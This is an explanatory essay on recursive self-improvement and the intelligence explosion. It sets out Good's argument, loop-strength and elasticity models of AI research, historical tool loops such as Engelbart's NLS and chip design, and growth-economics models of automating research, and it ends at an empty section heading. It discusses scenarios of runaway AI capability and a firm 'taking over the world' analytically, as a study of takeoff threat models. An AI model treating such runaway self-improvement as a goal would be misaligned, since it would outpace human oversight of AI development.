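# Recursive self-improvement, the intelligence explosion, and the choice between better tools and direct AI research

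## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI's own contribution to AI research. Recursive self-improvement has already begun. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Whether an explosion will follow is disputed. The disagreement is mostly about how much a better AI system speeds up the research that produces its successor, and whether that is enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. The answer also matters to anyone deciding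 how to divide a research budget between tools that make researchers faster and the research itself.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1951), in a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would pass from man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. The version that people still quote came fourteen years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With two steps filled in that Good left unstated (the fourth and fifth), it runs:

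1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human being can.
4. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The better machine is ultraintelligent too, so it could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
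6. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The weak point is the inference from the fifth step to the sixth. Steps one to five establish a sequence of machines, each better than the last, but not how much better each one is or how long it takes to design. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. Or suppose the gains stay the same size but each design takes twice as long as the last. In both cases, progress slows even though every premise is true.

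In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve itself. In one of his scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. A thousand units of work then yield about 6.908 units of improvement, and an AI that reinvests all of that raises the yield to 6.915. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, tried to supply this quantity with a "proportionality thesis", on which a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. That stops the gains from shrinking but isn't enough for acceleration. If every generation is ten percent better than the last and takes a year, growth stays at ten percent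 a year.

Step three has a second, less noticed gap. Good compared his machine with any single human being, but AI systems are designed by many people working together. In one of Yudkowsky's other scenarios, a lone human-level AI would add very little to a world economy full of clever people. The usual reply is that AI systems can run as many copies. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that thousands of people do frontier AI research and suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. That seems a good answer to the point about lone machines, but it does not resolve the question about returns.

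Philosophers have pursued that question most forcefully. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued that the case for an explosion rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that Chalmers's and Nick Bostrom's defences do not overcome the grounds for scepticism. A later paper, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities enough within a short time to matter for safety.

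### Competing definitions

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s; Good did not use it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the phrase to Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself. AI companies today use many copies of one model to help train another, rather than having a model rewrite itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reasonably asks what the "self" refers to. The best candidate is probably the whole system of staff, models and chips, since that is what gets faster or slower.

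People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. According to a note by two researchers at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from what AI can do to how AI improves. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), use it more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and add that "we are not there yet". AISI similarly notes that the term is a common name for full automation, and calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation". The press tends to use the strict sense, as in Axios's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner,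 2026). Clark has also described a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories' productivity compounds.

The strict definition marks a real milestone, but it depends on the share of the work that AI does, which doesn't determine how fast progress goes. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down, if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. Favaro and Clark expect compounding acceleration even if people keep choosing the research directions and AI does only the rest. Recursive self-improvement here therefore means, broadly, that AI helps build better AI, which helps build the next, whatever share of the work AI does. In that sense, it is clearly happening. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that a year's gain in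 Anthropic's benchmark scores would earlier have taken two years.

The stronger claim is that progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers, stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

"Intelligence explosion" also needs a definition, because people use it differently. GovAI uses it for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is presumably possible only in an equation. The term for that is *singularity*, but it is also used loosely. The economist William Nordhaus applies it to economic growth above 20% a year.

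### The inputs to AI progress

A developer who wants a more capable model can use more computing power, more or better data, or better methods. *Training compute*, the computing power used in a model's final training run, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Data includes the text a model first learns from and the worked examples and practice tasks that shape it afterwards.

Researchers call these methods algorithms and usually measure them by *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Algorithms and data are not always easy to separate, since a better way of filtering text can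 be counted as either.

Better algorithms come from *research effort*, which combines people, AI systems that do research, and the computing power to test ideas. This last input, *experiment compute*, is very large and easy to overlook. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and about 90% went into experiments. AI systems that do research also need computing power to run (*inference compute*), so automated research costs money even when it needs no salaries.

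These inputs form a loop. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Higher efficiency, together with training compute and data, produces a more capable model, which adds to research effort. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much an improvement at each stage improves the next.

### Elasticity, loop strength and the three regimes

Economists measure how strongly an input affects an output with the *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output changes when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If doubling the research staff raises the rate of discovery by 41%, the elasticity is 0.5, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41.

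Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *C* for AI capability and *Ȧ* for the amount by which *A* improves per month. In the simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues build with AI in it, *A* affects its own improvement in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, which is a direct loop from *A* to *Ȧ*. Past discoveries also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements, which is a loop from *A* through *C* to *Ȧ*. *Loop strength* is the product of the elasticities around a loop. Adding up the loops gives the total elasticity:

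total elasticity = ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*)

Here ε(*Ȧ*, *C*), for example, is the elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *C*. In an invented case, a one percent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a one percent gain in capability makes improvements arrive 0.5% faster, so the loop through AI has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct loop contributes 0.3, the total is 0.7. If AI then becomes twice as useful in research, the 0.5 becomes 1.0 and the total rises to 1.1.

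That change matters because the threshold is one. The growth rate of efficiency is *Ȧ* divided by *A*, so when *A* is one percent higher, *Ȧ* must also be one percent higher to keep the rate the same. If *Ȧ* increases by less than that, the rate falls as efficiency rises, and if it increases by more, the rate climbs without further help from outside.

The table shows how many months each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes if the first takes a year and all outside inputs stay fixed.

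| Doubling | Total elasticity 0.5 | Total elasticity 1 | Total elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| All five | 135 | 60 | 34 |

In the first column of results, growth slows, but efficiency keeps doubling at longer and longer intervals. The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, and any small change in the elasticity would turn it into one of the other two cases. In the last column, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, not a forecast. The calculation holds the elasticity at 1.5 forever, whereas Cunningham and colleagues think real elasticities will likely change as some inputs run short. If they do, acceleration could sustain itself for a time and then end.

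A total below one also does not rule out every kind of explosion. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort a hundredfold, capability could rise very fast for a while and then slow.

Loop strength also leaves out the *generation time*, the time one trip around the loop takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration and disclaims any argument from analogy. The multiplication factor also differs from total elasticity, since a factor above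 one produces steady exponential growth (the middle column of the table), while a total elasticity above one produces faster-than-exponential growth.

### Direct research and tooling

People who want to speed up AI progress can work at different points in the loop. *Direct research* is work that itself makes the next model more capable. One example is the Transformer, the neural-network design that all current frontier models use. Another is the mixture-of-experts model, which gets more out of a given amount of computation by sending each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

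*Tooling* is work that makes the people or AI systems doing direct research more productive. One example is Claude Code, the agent Anthropic's engineers use to delegate programming work to Claude. Another is the automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site.

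One way to distinguish better tools from direct AI research is to imagine removing each contribution from a finished model. Deleting the code reviewer would leave the model no worse, whereas removing the Transformer would leave no model at all. Tools help only through the research that people later do with them, so their value depends on how much research is still to come. This benefit is measured as *uplift*, the factor by which AI use multiplies a researcher's output. Anthropic's division of its work into engineering and research doesn't match this distinction, because its engineers both build infrastructure and oversee the training of models.

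A coding model, an AI model that its developers train to be good at programming, is hard to classify as either a tool or direct research. Training it is direct research, because it makes the next model more capable. But the finished model also writes its developers' code, which makes it their most widely used tool. This overlap makes it harder to divide a budget between tools and research. The coding model is also the machine that Good had in mind in 1951, one that does its own programming.

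## Earlier tools that improved tools, and why none ran away

Coding models are the latest in a long line of tools that people have used to make better tools. Blacksmiths forge their own hammers, and programmers use old compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run) to produce new ones. If loops like these tended to run away, one of them should have done so by now. The economist Robin Hanson began a long argument with Yudkowsky on this point in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from it. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

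### UberTool

In Hanson's definition, one type of tool *aids* another if people use the first when they improve the second. Aids can form a cycle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the aids are strong, the whole set may improve unusually fast, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. These two conditions closely resemble generation time and loop strength. Most storms soon die out. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

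He then asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a business plan. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it wants to spend millions on improving them rapidly. It might sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers. It will compete openly and "take over the world" only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. With a prize that size, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

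Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a threshold. From that answer, an investor can learn how big the result must be, but not what to look for in the self-improvement loop.

The plan also requires two things that don't have to occur together. UberTool's tools must speed up their own improvement, and this must happen faster inside one firm than in the rest of the world combined. Tools could improve at an accelerating rate everywhere without any firm pulling ahead, and a firm with a good secret could lead for a while without any acceleration.

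### Engelbart's attempt

Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, came closest to trying it. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force written at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Engelbart (1962) proposed to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems by giving each of them the constant help of a computer with a screen, and developing new ways of working to go with it. He thought the gains in intellectual effectiveness could be comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

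His strategy, which he came to call bootstrapping, was to go for the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones, so he wanted to start with computer programmers. He listed nine reasons, most of them practical. For example, you can easily check whether a program works, which makes it easier to tell whether a programmer has improved. The ninth reason was that his own research would need a great deal of programming, so whatever helped programmers would speed up the research.

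Engelbart recommended choosing four to six people and telling them to get better at whatever programming their research required. He didn't think they would need careful measurements at first, because real gains would be obvious. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, the group would adopt a more scientific approach. Later, one group would keep building tools for the researchers while another turned the results into systems for outside users. This was an early plan for splitting a budget between tools and the work they support.

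The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began funding the project in 1963, and by 1968 the team had a working system called NLS. That December, Engelbart demonstrated it for ninety minutes at a conference in San Francisco. He showed the mouse, on-screen editing and shared documents, with colleagues joining by video from their laboratory thirty miles away. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby, an engineer who was in the audience, recalled that he was "completely blown away" and talked his way into a job with the team. The computer scientist Andy van Dam, quoted in *Historic Firsts*, was impressed that the team "had built tools to build tools", and forty years later he still called it mind-boggling.

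Engelbart's team used NLS to develop NLS itself. In the memoir that Irby introduces, Engelbart describes how the team moved the system to a different kind of computer. The programmers wrote the new version using the old one, compiled it on their own machine and sent it over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to the University of Utah for testing. Engelbart thought the job took remarkably little time, and he credited this partly to NLS and partly to the network. He gives no figures, so his account is good evidence that NLS helped the team improve it, but poor evidence of how much.

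After the demonstration, Engelbart and his colleagues were sure that everyone would want to start augmenting. "Well, it didn't happen," he wrote. The group grew to about 45 people by 1976, but the following year SRI transferred the business to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and most of the team scattered. Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. By Engelbart's own account, he had significant support until 1977, although after 1974 more of it was for other organisations' goals. The later date makes the case more telling, because it means the team had at least ten years to bootstrap. Yet, as Hanson observed, the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

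The team's ideas were more successful than the team itself. Irby and at least four of his colleagues went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where they built a personal workstation based on those ideas. Another member worked on Xerox's Star computer and then managed the Macintosh project at Apple.

### Brains or trade

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools weren't recursive enough because they left the hardest part of the work to the human brain. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text on a screen is far better than retyping it. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the intellectual labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, the 20% improvement he expected would be only 2%. The rest of the labour is thinking up good sentences and arguments, which a mouse doesn't help with. A mouse doesn't help with thinking up the next tool either, so a researcher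 might get through 20% more office work but be only 2% better at the part that leads to further improvements.

Yudkowsky compared this with an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster. A programmer who runs it on its own code may get a compiler that is 50% faster. Running it again achieves nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slow one. Other loops can fade more gradually. If a first boost of 50% leads to a second of 10% and a third of 1%, productivity ends up about two-thirds higher than it began and stays there. An office manager would welcome that gain, but it isn't enough to outperform a world with a thousand times as many brains.

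He reserved the word "recursion" for cases where a tool improves the process that does the improving. For example, an AI that relies on an algorithm to store and retrieve memories could write a better one, adopt it, and take on the next problem with a better memory. This was a thought experiment in 2008, but researchers have since built agents that rewrite parts of their own code.

Hanson instead argued in *Friendly Teams* that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up among a large community of people who make and use tools. He therefore doubted that a trip forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. He added his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", about how readily futurists imagine small groups that can do everything for themselves. Isolated groups do become more capable over time,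 he argued, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead. On this view, UberTool would fail because its secrecy would cut the firm off from everyone else's improvements.

Part of Engelbart's experience fits this well. By the mid-1970s, his system could lay out pages of mixed text and pictures, but customers needed a terminal that cost $10,000 to $15,000 to use the feature, and people who had never had it didn't know they needed it. The team couldn't make the hardware cheap on its own. To connect simpler terminals, it built a box around Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, which Intel had designed for other customers.

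Yudkowsky accepted much of Hanson's argument. If a firm creates only 1% of the technical progress it uses, becoming 50% better at creating it speeds up the firm's total progress by half a percent. He didn't think Engelbart could have taken off even with his own chip factory and power station, because using computers to make computers gives too weak an advantage to compound. He disagreed with Hanson about AI, arguing that an AI able to take over more and more of the thinking now done by the outside world would no longer have to wait for others to do it.

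Hanson doubted that minds would be so easy to improve. He compared them with cities, which work well because many details fit together. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a city far better than all the others. He thought minds would improve gradually too, because their parts also depend on one another in intricate ways.

Engelbart's case can't settle this, since his team was small and its tools didn't do the thinking, and either fact would be enough to explain the outcome. Trade explains why no single firm ran away, but not why a whole industry, with hundreds of firms improving one another's tools, didn't accelerate without limit.

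### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal. Around 1800, the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe for cutting screws, in which a long master screw moves the cutting tool steadily along a turning metal bar. Any irregularities in the master screw show up in every screw the lathe cuts. But a skilled worker can even out some of the errors in a new screw by hand and use it as the master screw of the next lathe, which then cuts better screws.

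Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a similar method for making flat surfaces, which machine tools need to guide their moving parts. Two metal plates can fit together perfectly even if one is slightly hollow and the other bulges to match, but three plates that all fit one another must be flat. Workers could scrape three rough plates against each other, pair by pair, until they had surfaces flatter than any they had started with. By the 1850s Whitworth had a machine that could measure differences of a millionth of an inch.

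The feedback therefore came through precision, which made metal parts cheaper and more reliable. But people still had to mine the coal, smelt the iron and design the next machine. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the self-copying factories that some people expect from nanotechnology. Such a factory might make 25%, 50% or even 99% of its own parts and still need someone to supply the last expensive component. The benefit of precision probably also shrank, because once parts fitted well enough to be interchangeable, making them ten times more accurate did little to speed up the building of the next lathe.

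The gains also spread quickly. Whitworth, James Nasmyth and Richard Roberts all worked for Maudslay before starting their own firms, much as Engelbart's staff later took his ideas to Xerox. Toolmakers sold their machines to firms that built locomotives, textile machinery and guns, and later to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Most of the benefit went to those industries and their customers, and toolmaking remained a fairly small trade.

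Machine tools were part of the shift to industry, one of the great transitions on Hanson's list. Economic growth rose to a much higher rate than farming societies had known, but in the richest countries it then settled at a few percent a year.

### Computers that design chips

Computers and chips form a tighter loop. In 1971 Intel released the 4004, a chip with about 2,300 transistors that its engineers had laid out largely by hand. A large AI chip now has more than a hundred billion, too many to lay out that way. Engineers instead use a specialised language to describe what the circuit should do. Software turns the description into a network of simple logic circuits, places them on the chip, routes the wires between them and simulates the result so that engineers can find mistakes before manufacturing. This software runs on computers whose chips were designed earlier by the same process.

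A tool can be indispensable and still have a low elasticity, so the fact that modern chips would be impossible without the loop doesn't show that the loop is very strong. Losing the design software would halt the industry, but making it one percent better might speed up progress by much less than one percent. One reason is that the work grew along with the tools. Faster computers let engineers design more complicated chips, which took more computing to design.

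The chip industry's record suggests a total elasticity below one. Moore's law is the observation, by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Roughly that pace held for decades, but maintaining it took a growing research effort. If the elasticity had been one or more, the extra effort should have made the doublings come faster. The doublings didn't speed up, even though engineers used each generation of chips to help design the next.

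Design software also doesn't cover the slowest steps. People still have to develop new manufacturing processes and build the factories, and a finished design spends months in production. Yudkowsky remarked that when a laboratory shows a 50% improvement in some piece of computer hardware, the improvement is usually reported in the news but not commercialized, because that would require a new factory. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950. It would have had the machine and a good deal of software, but not the factories that made its chips.

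No chipmaker could keep the gains to itself, either. The two largest suppliers of design software, Synopsys and Cadence, sell to competing companies, so a better tool soon reaches all of them. Competition then passes much of the benefit to people who buy computers. A chipmaker that developed a better tool in-house could keep it secret, but it would still depend on other companies for most of the progress it used. Yudkowsky described the general choice as one between giving a firm's own people a 10% boost and selling the product to give lots of people a 10% boost.

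### What a runaway loop would need

Above all, the loop would have to speed up the work that limits progress. In each of these cases, much of that work was thinking, and people still had to do most of it. AI is different because it already does some of that thinking, and a model that gets better at reasoning gets better at work that lathes and text editors couldn't do. This is the best reason to doubt that the history of tools is a guide to AI. But AI still partly fits that history, because people still direct the research, and a small share of slow work can hold up a lot of fast work.

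The gains would also have to carry over from one round to the next without shrinking too quickly. The self-optimising compiler's gains run out almost at once, while those from machine tools probably shrank gradually. AI does better than the compiler because a more capable model can find improvements that its predecessor could not. The history of earlier tools can't show how soon those improvements become too hard to find, because that depends on AI research itself.

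Yudkowsky argued that improvements cascade faster as a system becomes more "self-swallowing", meaning that it takes in more of the production and research it depends on. AI software has an advantage over machinery here, because a company can put thousands of copies of a better model to work at once, whereas Maudslay's successors had to build every lathe separately. But AI companies still buy most of their chips and electricity from others. Software can therefore improve quickly, while new hardware arrives only as fast as factories can make it.

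UberTool's investors would also need the firm to make most of its own progress and keep that progress from leaking out. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have little to exchange because their designs had so little in common. That expectation has not held up well, since frontier models now share the Transformer design and AI companies sell the coding agents that their own engineers use. Hanson suggested in a 1999 essay that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for human in conversation. That has not held up well either, since single language models can now do this and also write software. Ideas still spread between AI companies, as Hanson would predict, but one company's model can do a far wider range of work than any earlier toolmaker's product.

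That makes a lone winner somewhat easier to imagine than it was in Engelbart's day, but self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require one. Companies that copy one another's best ideas could all speed up together if the feedback loop they share is strong enough.

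## When economic growth can feed on itself

The economy is a much older feedback loop. People find better ways to make things, the extra output supports more people, and some of those people find still better ways. Growth economists have spent decades working out when such a loop speeds up and when it fades. Several current models of AI research start from an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, published in 1995.

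### Why ideas drive growth

Only one worker at a time can use a lathe, but any number of workshops can use Whitworth's method for making flat plates without leaving less of it for the others. Economists call ideas like this *nonrival*. Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that this property leads to increasing returns to scale. Suppose a country doubles its workers, land and machines. It can double its output by copying everything it already does, using the same ideas. If its ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. Ideas can therefore keep raising income per person, whereas extra machines help less and less once every worker has plenty of them.

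A larger population has an advantage in developing technology because it contains more people who might have a good idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has it. In models that Paul Romer and others built around 1990, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubled the growth rate of technology. Jones (1995) objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that industrialised countries had greatly expanded their research without a matching rise in growth.

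### Jones's equation

Jones proposed a modified version:

*Ȧ* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology in general, not just algorithmic efficiency, and *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a year. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much, because some of them pursue the same discovery or get in one another's way.

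The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of existing technology. If β is above 1, the absolute amount also shrinks each year.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*Ȧ*/*A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

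If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, only *A* changes on the right-hand side of the equation, and the growth rate falls as *A* rises. A β of 0.5 gives a total elasticity of 0.5, so each doubling of technology takes 41% longer than the one before. With a β of 3, each doubling takes eight times as long as the last, and growth soon falls towards zero.

To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to rise fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 3, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year sustains technological growth of 1% a year. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the research workforce grows rather than its size, and the workforce's growth ultimately depends on population growth.

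### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in many industries, products and firms. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Productivity growth per unit of research effort has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, halving about every 13 years.

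Researchers might be as productive as ever but spread over many more products, so that each gets less attention. That could also explain the figure for the whole economy, but it can't explain the figure for chips, which follows one measure of one product. The chip figure is good evidence that β is above zero.

But β is much smaller for chips than for the whole economy. An 18-fold increase in chip researchers is about four doublings, and over the same period chip density doubled some twenty times. If λ is 1, that makes β about 0.2. For the whole economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes a λ of 1 and a β of 3 from work by Bloom and his co-authors. Chip research has become much harder, but only slowly relative to the progress it has made. Feedback strong enough to keep accelerating progress in one field could therefore easily fade in another.

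### When better technology supports more researchers

So far the number of researchers has come from outside the equation. Suppose instead that it depends on technology, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*^φ. The exponent φ (phi) is an elasticity: when technology improves by 1%, the number of researchers rises by φ percent. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

*Ȧ*/*A* = constant × *A*^(λφ − β)

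If λφ is less than β, growth still fades as technology advances. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if λφ is greater, every improvement raises the growth rate and growth explodes. This threshold is the same as a total elasticity of one. The direct loop, from technology to its own improvement, contributes 1 − β, and the loop through researchers contributes λφ. Their sum exceeds one exactly when λφ exceeds β.

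With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5, the exponent is −0.1 if φ is 0.5, and each doubling of technology lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If φ is 1, the exponent is 0.3, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 23%. An economy with this higher φ, whose technology starts out growing at 2% a year, reaches a singularity after 167 years. Most of the change comes near the end, with technology at about 21 times its starting level after a century and more than 2,000 times after 150 years.

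The economist Michael Kremer used a loop like this in 1993 to explain the very long run of human history. For most of that history, better farming fed more children, the population grew until incomes fell back to bare subsistence, and the larger population had more ideas. Kremer found that growth rates had risen greatly over the last million years, roughly in proportion to population. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts, his equations produce hyperbolic growth, which leads to a singularity. In Jones's notation, growth proportional to population means a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so any positive φ is enough for hyperbolic growth. Growth can also be hyperbolic with a positive β, as long as technology supports enough extra people.

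The early part of this record is very weak. Kremer's series begins with an estimate of 125,000 people in one million BC. Estimates this early rest on guesses about how many hunter-gatherers a given area of land could feed and how much land they occupied. A growth rate calculated from two of these guesses, hundreds of thousands of years apart, is hardly a measurement. Historians disagree widely even about the populations of ancient empires.

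A few sudden jumps, such as the shifts to farming and industry on Hanson's list, could also fit the scattered data points about as well as a smooth curve. The smooth curve implies that growth sped up because there were more people, while the jumps would mean that it sped up when people made a few particular discoveries, and population may have had much less to do with it. Under either explanation, growth did increase in the recent shift from farming societies to industrial ones, but the million-year trend is too uncertain to be strong evidence in an argument about AI.

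Kremer's loop no longer works in rich countries. Better technology there has come with fewer births, so φ has fallen to zero or below. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models what would happen if fertility stayed below the replacement level, as it already is in high-income countries. With fewer and fewer researchers, new ideas would eventually stop coming, and living standards would level off while the population shrank towards zero.

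Research has kept growing because more people go to university and a larger share of them become researchers. Jones and John Fernald estimated in 2014 that such changes may account for up to three-quarters of US growth over the previous 50 years. These changes can't go on forever, because no country can employ more than its whole population in research. China and India can still add many more researchers, as can countries that remove barriers to women, but these are also one-time gains. A lasting replacement for population growth would have to come from machines that do research.

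### Automating production and automating research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones first circulated in 2017, treats AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. It divides work into many tasks. People do each task until firms automate it, after which capital, meaning machines and software, does it.

The results depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If it is above one, a firm can do without people by using enough machines. If it is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarcest one limits output. A restaurant with unlimited food still can't serve dinner without cooks. Aghion and colleagues focus on complements because, if machines could replace researchers that easily, ordinary investment would have been enough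 to make growth explode without AI.

Suppose first that firms automate only the production of goods. If they automate every task, machines can build more machines without human labor. If technology also keeps improving at a steady rate, the growth rate rises without limit, although it is finite on any given date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

If firms instead automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, they get ever closer to full automation, yet growth settles at a steady rate. In one simulation, capital's share of income levels off at about a third even though machines end up doing almost every task. The reason is an effect that economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and people spend a smaller part of their income on it. Farming, for example, was once a large part of the economy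 and is now a very small one, after two centuries of better machinery. Spending shifts to whatever is still hard to improve, and slow progress there holds down overall growth.

A single burst of automation in research speeds up discovery for a while. It leaves technology permanently more advanced but does not change its long-run growth rate. Continual automation raises that rate, because as machines take over more tasks, the same number of researchers can concentrate on the few that remain, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. If this made each researcher 6% more effective every year, and β were 3, technology would grow by 2% a year with no population growth.

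Fully automating research has a larger effect, because capital then replaces *L* in Jones's equation, and capital grows as technology raises output. Aghion and colleagues prove that if β is below one, technology and incomes reach a singularity, which they call a Type II explosion, even if people still make all the goods.

With the β of 3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, the condition on β fails and there would be no explosion in this case. People would still make the goods, so capital would grow too slowly to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research, and growth would fade. That changes if machines also take over production, because each machine then helps to build more machines, at a rate that rises with technology. Solving the two equations together shows that *Ȧ* ends up proportional to *A* squared for any β and any λ above zero, so the total elasticity is two,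 well above the threshold. For the economy as a whole, automating production may matter as much as automating research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also conclude that full automation of production would be enough by itself to raise growth dramatically.

Partial automation can also produce a singularity, but only if tasks are easier to substitute for one another than Aghion and colleagues think likely. They work through the borderline case, where the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. If machines did half the tasks in both production and research, and β were 0.5, growth would explode as long as a 1% improvement in technology raised output by more than 0.5%.

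### Tasks that resist automation

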